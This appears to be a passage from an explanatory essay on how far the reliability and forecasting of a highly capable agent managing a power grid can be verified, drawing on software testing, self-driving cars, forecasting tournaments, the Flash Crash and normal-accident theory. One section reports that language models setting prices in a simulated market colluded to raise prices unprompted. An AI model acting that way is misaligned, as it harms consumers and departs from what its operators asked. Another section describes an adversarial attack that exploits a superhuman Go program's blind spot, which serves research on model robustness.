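One approach is to extrapolate from debugging, since programs usually improve as developers fix them. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates. For a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, the line reaches their target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about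 340,000 years of testing. The same calculation for five other programs gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The method also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

Testing faster than real time works better for systems that make few decisions. If a system gets one input a day and testers can check ten a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. An agent that schedules a grid's power stations a day ahead is such a system, unlike one that constantly corrects the voltage. Butler and Finelli add that slow systems usually need longer to compute each answer, and that someone has to check whether each answer is right.

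Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They write that the reliability demanded of critical software is often near or beyond the state of the art, and that it is usually not rigorously demonstrated for software in the most critical roles.

Later work has mostly kept to this view. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still thought it impossible to demonstrate very high dependability soundly before software goes into operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but also states that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software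 Reliability*, warns against giving up on numbers altogether, shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and argues that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

The difficulty also arises only at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. By the rule of three, 10,000 units could establish that rate by running for about four months without a failure.

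### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers often try to make a very reliable system by combining several moderately reliable parts. Suppose a substation has several relays, any one of which can disconnect a faulty line, and each relay fails to act in one fault out of 1,000. If the relays fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances. But if 1% of each relay's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, such as a wrong setting that a technician copied to every relay, they will all fail together in at least one fault out of 100,000, however many relays there are. When several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason, it is called a *common-cause failure*.

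| Number of relays | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 1% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

With three relays, the shared cause makes total failure 10,000 times as likely. A fourth relay would barely reduce the risk, but halving the number of shared causes would halve it.

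Butler and Finelli accept that physical parts can fail almost independently if they have separate power supplies, housings and shielding. Software is different, because every copy of a program has the same bugs. One response is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write their own programs from the same specification and the programs vote on each output.

If three such programs each err on one input in a million, get one input a second and fail independently, two of them will err on the same input about once in 100 million hours. If their failures aren't independent, the voting system might never fail, or it might fail as often as once in a hundred hours. Testers can find out only by looking for joint failures directly, and showing that these are rare enough takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program.

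A shorter test can make programs look independent when they aren't. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Testers who concluded that the programs fail independently would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that would examine up to 100 radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment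 had helped debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million further random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the 27 never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times, so even it was right in 99% of cases.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Similar training at one university doesn't explain the shared failures, because all the common faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

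The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong when a computer rounds off. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

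Voting would still have helped. Based on the published counts, if three of the 27 programs were picked at random, at least two would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, while the average single program would fail on about 700. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been about 640-fold if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini also find clear evidence, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that using different versions improves reliability somewhat.

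The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson say they don't know whether the result extends to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied that these critics had misdescribed it. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the main finding.

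Interest in the idea has returned. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions of a program because language models make code so cheap to produce. Versions written by one model, or by several models with similar training, may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### What simulation leaves out

Three billion hours of simulated operation are easy to get. Ten thousand computers, each running a model of the grid 34 times faster than real time, would produce them in a year. But the rule of three would then bound the model's failure rate rather than the grid's, because the model contains only the faults its builders put in.

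Testers can save time by concentrating on dangerous scenarios and weighting each result by how often the scenario occurs. Suppose a certain kind of storm comes once in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years, and the agent mishandles 1% of the simulated ones. Such storms then account for one failure per billion hours. Testers can measure the 1% by simulating thousands of storms, but they have to estimate the storm's frequency from weather records that may go back only 150 years. If such storms are ten times as common as estimated, the agent will fail in them ten times as often. The estimate also leaves out failures in scenarios that nobody thought of, however common those scenarios are.

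A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how a procedure can work in ordinary conditions and fail in rare ones. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this worked well in smaller outages. This time nearly a third of the city lost power. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars made traffic jams worse. Waymo paused its service.

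A simulation of one car at one dark traffic signal would probably have shown no problem, because the trouble came from many cars needing help from the same few people. According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

### The record of self-driving cars

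*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, for about 500 years, to show that they were safer. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves.

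Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Luck may have kept the count low, but 3 crashes would be unlikely if the expected number over that distance were above about 9. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common.

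This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries on the roads where they drive, but it doesn't yet establish their death rate. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Waymo cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these are all crashes that human drivers had, so they are poor evidence about whether the software would cause fatal crashes in unfamiliar ways.

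The statistics also exclude freeways, come from cities with little snow and combine many versions of the software. The cars have had recurring trouble with construction zones on freeways. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that in June Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because they all had a fault that kept them from recognising freeway construction zones and ramp closures. Further incidents followed, and Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that California barred the cars from freeways from 11 November, after three of them entered an active construction closure. Waymo says the incidents at that site involved no collisions or injuries.

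Developers also need evidence that their fixes work. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from driving past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, began investigating a year later whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents came after the update.

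A large fleet collects evidence thousands of times faster than a single car, but a fault in its software is in every car at once.

### What a highly capable agent gains

A highly capable agent could test a system much better than today's testers can by searching for the situations most likely to make it fail. It could find in an afternoon a bug that would otherwise take years to appear. It could also estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster by working out how likely the events leading to it are. If a blackout requires a storm, a stuck switch and a failed backup generator, records may show how often each occurs. The agent would still have to know how often they occur together, since a storm can jam the switch and also flood the generator.

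Proofs can replace a lot of testing. Suppose a proof makes engineers 99% sure that a program can never cause a certain failure. In the remaining 1% of cases, the program has an unknown chance p of failing each hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing and then fails in the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than about 1/(2.7n), whatever p is. After a million hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next hour is at most about 0.01/2,700,000, or four in a billion. Without the proof, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put that chance at one in a million.

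The 99% is the weak point because it has to account for the risk that the proof's assumptions about chips, relays or generators are false. The only way to learn how often such assumptions fail is to see how earlier proofs held up in use. The agent could reduce this risk by designing systems that are easier to analyse. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designs that suit mathematical proof and have few interacting components, so that engineers can model how they fail.

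Other evidence takes time to gather, however capable the agent is. Suppose Spain wants to be 95% confident, from the agent's record alone, that the agent will cause a national blackout no more than once a century. By the rule of three, that would take 300 years of operation without a blackout. Thirty countries with similar grids could gather that much experience in ten years, but only if their grids fail independently. European grids may not, because they are connected to one another.

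Kalra and Paddock recommend running pilot studies and revising rules as evidence comes in. A grid company could first let the agent run a small region, with engineers ready to take over, and then extend its control as its operating record grows. This limits the damage from a failure while the company has the least evidence about the agent, but some faults might appear only when the agent runs the whole country's grid.

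## Forecasting people, markets and other agents

Millions of customers on a power grid decide when to cook and when to charge their cars, and companies decide how much power to offer and at what price. Programs now make many of these decisions for them. An agent would still have to predict these decisions even if it knew the condition of every relay in Spain. Unlike the weather, people and programs can react to the agent's forecasts, sometimes in order to defeat them.

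### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a million electric cars in Spain charge overnight, each drawing 7 kilowatts, and the agent announces that power will be cheapest at 2 a.m. If every owner waits for that hour, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of what Spain uses on a typical night, and power at 2 a.m. is no longer cheap.

The agent can sometimes allow for this reaction. Let q be the share of owners that it announces will charge at 2 a.m. Owners avoid the hour if they expect it to be busy, so say that the actual share is 0.8 − 0.6q. If the agent announces 20%, then 68% of owners charge at 2 a.m. If it announces 50%, then 50% do, and the forecast comes true even though everyone has heard it. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed in 1954 that a forecast like this exists whenever the reaction changes continuously with the announcement.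 (The gas plant that does the opposite of whatever the agent announces has no such forecast, because its reaction jumps from on to off.)

To find the right forecast, the agent has to know how people react or learn it by trial and error. If it announces the previous night's share each night, the share goes from 20% to 68%, then 39%, then 56%, and gradually settles at 50%. But if each extra percentage point in the announcement lowers the share by 1.5 points, the same procedure makes the swings grow.

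Other forecasts cause the events they predict. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the forecaster announces that the bank is safe, customers may leave their money there, and that forecast comes true too. More data about the bank won't show which forecast is right, because the outcome depends on what the forecaster announces.

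### Competitors who use up a pattern

AI Impacts thinks it is probably better to model markets as "anti-inductive" than as chaotic, though chaos may play some part in them. In most fields, a pattern that has held for years will probably hold next year, but in a market people search for patterns and trade on them until they disappear. A trader who notices that power prices always rise on Fridays will buy on Thursdays, which raises Thursday's price and shrinks the Friday rise.

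Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The founder didn't expect to multiply the money that much again, because the AI had already taken the easy profits and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

Events such as elections are as predictable as before, but an AI may earn nothing from forecasting them because the price already reflects the information it uses. To forecast the price itself, each trader has to predict what the other traders will do, while they are trying to do the same.

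### Opponents who look for weak points

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge certain large ring-shaped groups of stones and let an opponent surround them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three ways of defending Go programs against such attacks, and newly trained attackers beat all three.

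KataGo had trained on millions of games against itself, and this weakness hardly ever mattered in them. An average failure rate means little when an opponent can choose the situation. Suppose the rule of three shows that a grid agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one ordinary hour in a million. An attacker who can identify and recreate the conditions that led to the mistake could cause it every time.

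### Predicting a child's grades

People are also hard to predict when they never hear the forecast and have no reason to defeat it. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, measured this difficulty using a study that had followed thousands of American children born around 2000 in 20 large cities. Researchers in 160 teams received data on the children from birth to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers withheld some of the outcomes to test the predictions.

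*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which teams predicted children's grades. Teams had 12,942 facts about each child and could train their models on 2,121 children whose grades they knew. The best model had an R² of 0.19, where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Its typical error was only about 10% smaller than that of guessing the average. Of the five other outcomes, the best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

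(R² is hard to compare across the outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that 6% of families in the training data were evicted, while 21% had a layoff.)

Lundberg and colleagues split the average squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is a child's grade, X is all the data the model has on the child, and f(X) is the model's prediction. The first term is the *irreducible error*, which comes from children who look identical in the data but get different grades. The second is the *learning error*, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average grade of children with the same data, and it is the only term a better algorithm can shrink.

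To see where the errors came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. Some errors came from events after the data ended. One girl, Bella, had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His average that term was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15, and it recovered when his mother stopped him from working there.

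Other causes were already present but missing from the data. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning and her grandparents had helped the family. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which didn't convey how bad things were.

So "irreducible" error is irreducible only for a fixed set of data. A survey could have asked about Lola's neighbour, and a forecaster who checked on Charles every month would have known about the basement. But the interviews did not reveal any small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding thousands more questions would increase the learning error unless the number of children also grew, because even 12,942 yes-or-no answers have more possible combinations than the number of people who have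 ever lived.

New kinds of data may improve predictions more than longer surveys would. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) found that language models could predict the cognitive ability and education of British people born in 1958 from essays they wrote as children. These predictions were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, those based on genetic data or expert assessments.

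### The same songs with different winners

The Fragile Families data can't show how much uncertainty would remain if a forecaster knew everything about a child, because each child grows up only once. In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem by running the same small market several times.

In one experiment, 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight separate "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while those in a world also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

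The worlds had the same songs and, on average, the same kinds of listener, but different songs became hits. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. In a second experiment the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which increased listeners' influence on each other. The gap between hits and flops grew, and so did the differences between worlds. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

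Better data on the songs would not have removed this uncertainty. If a few early visitors to one world happened to like "Lockdown", later visitors saw the count and were more likely to try it. As with the pinball, tiny differences at the start grew into large ones. A forecaster who knew every visitor's taste and the order in which they would arrive might have predicted the winner, so "chance" here partly means details that nobody could collect in time. Even without them, a forecaster could learn from the eight worlds how widely a song's rank varies.

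In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review ways to estimate predictability, the upper limit on how accurate predictions can be. Better algorithms are worth developing only if the best existing method falls far short of this limit. They also note that the limit can change, for example when a natural disaster alters how predictable people's movements are. An agent managing a power grid might therefore find that the predictability of demand it measured in ordinary weeks no longer applies during an emergency.

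### AI forecasters and human experts

The limit on predicting a one-off event such as an election is very hard to measure, but tournaments can show how AI compares with the best humans. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models scored better than the human crowd but significantly worse than superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy.

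The gap has since closed almost completely. Each season Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 both teams forecast the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the outcomes became known between January and May. The table shows the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where a negative score means that the professionals did better. The summer result is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

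| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, but bots took four of the top ten, up from one in the spring.

ForecastBench, another test, gives similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives scores of 69.3 for superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's own model. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Both still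 make large errors, as the superforecasters' forecasts typically differ from the outcome by roughly 31 percentage points and the model's by roughly 32.

The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so comparing them with newer AI systems requires a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using this old baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The human baseline includes only 57 resolved questions from prediction markets, according to *The copier line*. On those questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI in the spring. By July one AI system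 ranked above the superforecasters.

All this evidence comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months, and there is little for longer horizons. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but they could all be wrong for the same reason. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months.

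### How much room is left above the experts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against expecting superintelligence soon, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple tools (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). They think forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error and that human experts are already close to the limit of accuracy.

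A tie with the experts fits this prediction, but it also fits the opposite view, since a forecaster that keeps improving has to match the experts before it can beat them. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the answer will be clear within about two years.

Some signs suggest that AI forecasters could still become more accurate. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they sometimes can't open web pages that people can read, misapply probability or are too confident. Developers could fix all of these faults, but it is unclear how much accuracy would improve.

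Even a small gain could be valuable. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error. If q is 50%, a forecaster who says 45% can expect a score of 0.2525, and one who says 50% can expect 0.25. A tournament would need about 1,500 such questions to detect the difference, so a tie over 99 questions doesn't rule out a difference of this size.

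Suppose a market sells a contract for 45 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens. If the better forecaster stakes 9% of its money on each of 1,000 independent events like this, its money typically grows about 150-fold. An AI that bets on hundreds of markets a week could place that many bets in a month or two, though its own bets and those of its competitors would soon move the prices.

The same advantage helps much less with decisions that can't be undone. A forecaster who staked everything on each bet would usually be bankrupt after two or three bets, despite knowing the true odds. Small advantages add up over many small decisions because luck averages out, which can't happen when an agent has to take one enormous risk.

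An agent can also make events more predictable by influencing them. In 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy might leave the euro, and this fear raised both countries' borrowing costs, which made leaving more likely. In July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Borrowing costs fell, and the bank never had to buy bonds under the programme it set up to keep the promise. The bank had enough money to determine which of two self-fulfilling expectations would come true, which an outside forecaster could only guess.

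To influence events well, an agent has to predict what would happen if it acted differently, which is harder to learn from past data. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes because a bad economy makes them win. About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and its experts thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real country.

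### When automated agents meet

On 6 May 2010 an American mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. According to the report US market regulators published that September, the company's trading program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

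High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. Other traders' systems detected the unusual prices and paused, which left even fewer buyers. Share indexes fell 5 or 6% in a few minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and by 3 p.m. most prices had largely recovered.

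The Flash Crash did not require any program to malfunction. The fund's program relied on the assumption that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers, which is usually true. People still dispute how much each participant contributed, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, including on that day. A highly capable agent running the fund's program would probably have noticed that the price was collapsing and stopped selling. But it could not have known in advance how all the other programs would react, because their owners kept the rules secret. The five-second pause worked without requiring anyone to predict the crash.

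More capable programs can also produce outcomes that their owners didn't ask for. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models soon charged more than competing firms normally would, though nobody had told them to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested AI buyers and sellers in a simulated marketplace. The buyers tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a seller's speed 10 to 30 times as valuable as its quality.

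Agents may also make the same mistakes at the same time if they run on similar models. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, describes bot makers who added the model Grok to their systems because its errors differed from those of the other models. An agent managing a power grid can't fix the problem this way because it doesn't choose which models its customers use. If a million cars rely on the same model to find the cheapest hour to charge, they could all start at 2 a.m., even without an announcement.

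## How accidents arise from the way parts interact

In the Flash Crash, trading programs that each did what their owners intended together caused a market to crash. Power stations and grids can fail in a similar way. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have such failures occasionally, however skilled their operators are. If so, a better operator would not be enough to prevent blackouts on the Spanish grid.

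### Complexity and coupling

Perrow notes that any part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and staff. Designers add alarms and backups to deal with single failures. But sometimes two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, defeating the safeguards and confusing the operators.

This happens most easily where parts affect each other in unplanned or hidden ways, which Perrow calls *interactive complexity*. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* contrasts the assembly line with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, which gives faults another way to spread.

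The other property is *tight coupling*, where a disturbance in one part reaches others quickly and leaves little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so its collapse may be disastrous without being hard to understand. Perrow expects *normal accidents* in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. These accidents are "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though they may be very rare. Perrow attributes most accidents to ordinary component failures that somebody could have prevented.

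Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from someone who can see the whole system, while complex interactions require people on the spot who can notice something odd and act on it. Perrow doubts that one organisation can do both. He wants society to redesign, shrink or give up systems whose failure could kill hundreds of people.

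### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of an accident on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's reactor heated water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water passed its heat to a second loop, which made steam for the turbine. A tank called the *pressuriser* kept the pressure in the first loop steady, and a relief valve on top of it could let steam out.

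The accident began at 36 seconds past 4 a.m.

| Time since the start | What was happening | What the operators saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pumps that supply the second loop stop, and the turbine shuts down. | The first alarm sounds. More than 100 follow within minutes. |
| 8 seconds | The relief valve has opened to reduce the pressure. The reactor shuts down but still produces heat. | The plant is responding normally. |
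| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open. | A light shows that the valve's power is off, so they assume it has closed. |
| 14 seconds | Emergency pumps start, but two closed valves block their water for eight minutes. | The pumps are running. Nobody notices two warning lights, one of them under a maintenance tag. |
| 2 minutes | Pressure drops sharply, and pumps automatically inject about 3,800 litres of cooling water a minute. | The water level in the pressuriser is rising. |
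| 4½ minutes | The reactor is losing water through the relief valve. | There seems to be too much water, so they turn off one injection pump and slow the other. |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor begins to boil. Steam pushes water into the pressuriser. | The level rises further. |
| 32 minutes | Water leaving the core is hotter than 370°C, the top of the instruments' range. | They think the instruments have failed. |
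| 74 to 101 minutes | The main cooling pumps shake because they are pumping steam. | They turn the pumps off to protect them. |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The core is partly uncovered and badly overheated. | Someone finally has a backup valve closed, which stops the leak. |

(The temperature readings at 32 minutes come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.)

The operators were following their training, which was never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure. They also had no instrument for the water level in the reactor vessel. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had thought such an instrument necessary. The operators judged the vessel's level from the level in the pressuriser, which was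 filling while the reactor emptied.

More than half the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Little radioactivity escaped, and the NRC estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average extra dose of about a sixth of a chest X-ray. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and thinks the operators would have easily handled any one of them on its own.

A highly capable agent could probably have found the leak within minutes by checking all the readings against a physical model of the reactor. Pressure was falling while temperature stayed constant, which should have suggested a leak. Water was collecting in the basement, and the pipe below the relief valve was much too hot. Some of the evidence was ambiguous, though. The pipe was usually hot because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators had a reason to ignore the heat.

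Perrow lists "indirect information" and "limited understanding" among the features that make a system complex. By this definition, the same plant is less complex for an operator who understands it better. An agent that could watch every part of the plant at once might ease the conflict between central and local decisions. But it would not loosen the coupling, and it would still depend on the plant's sensors.

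### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They watched aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck, and air traffic control centres.

On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop a landing. Decisions normally follow rank, but when work speeds up, they pass to whoever knows the most about the problem. Crews train constantly, and several people watch each critical step. The navy also rewards people for reporting their own mistakes. A seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool,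 and the next day it held a ceremony to commend the seaman.

This suggests that an organisation can combine central and local control by switching between them. But the *Carl Vinson* could stop flying because its planes had somewhere else to land. Perrow similarly argues that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft apart. These organisations may owe part of their record to slack that a nuclear reactor or a power grid does not have.

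An agent running a grid could copy many of these practices. It could report its own errors promptly and rehearse without getting tired. Replacing many people who notice different things would be harder, because ten copies of the same agent watching a control room might all overlook the same sign, a common-cause failure.

### The record of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the military had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful, and no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident.

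Sagan found many close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence, took it for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, that alarm was wired wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove towards the runway flashing the car's lights to stop them.

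Safeguards also created dangers. In 1968 a B-52 was circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. The plane caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, the explosion might have looked like the attack the crew was there to report.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. According to Perrow, Sagan also strengthened the theory by showing how groups protect their own interests, for example when a unit plays down its mistakes and nobody learns from them. But somebody or something stopped each of these incidents before it caused a nuclear explosion, which a supporter of high-reliability research could count as a success.

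An agent that did not care about its reputation would have less reason to hide mistakes, though its owners might still want to hide them.

### Whether anyone can test these theories

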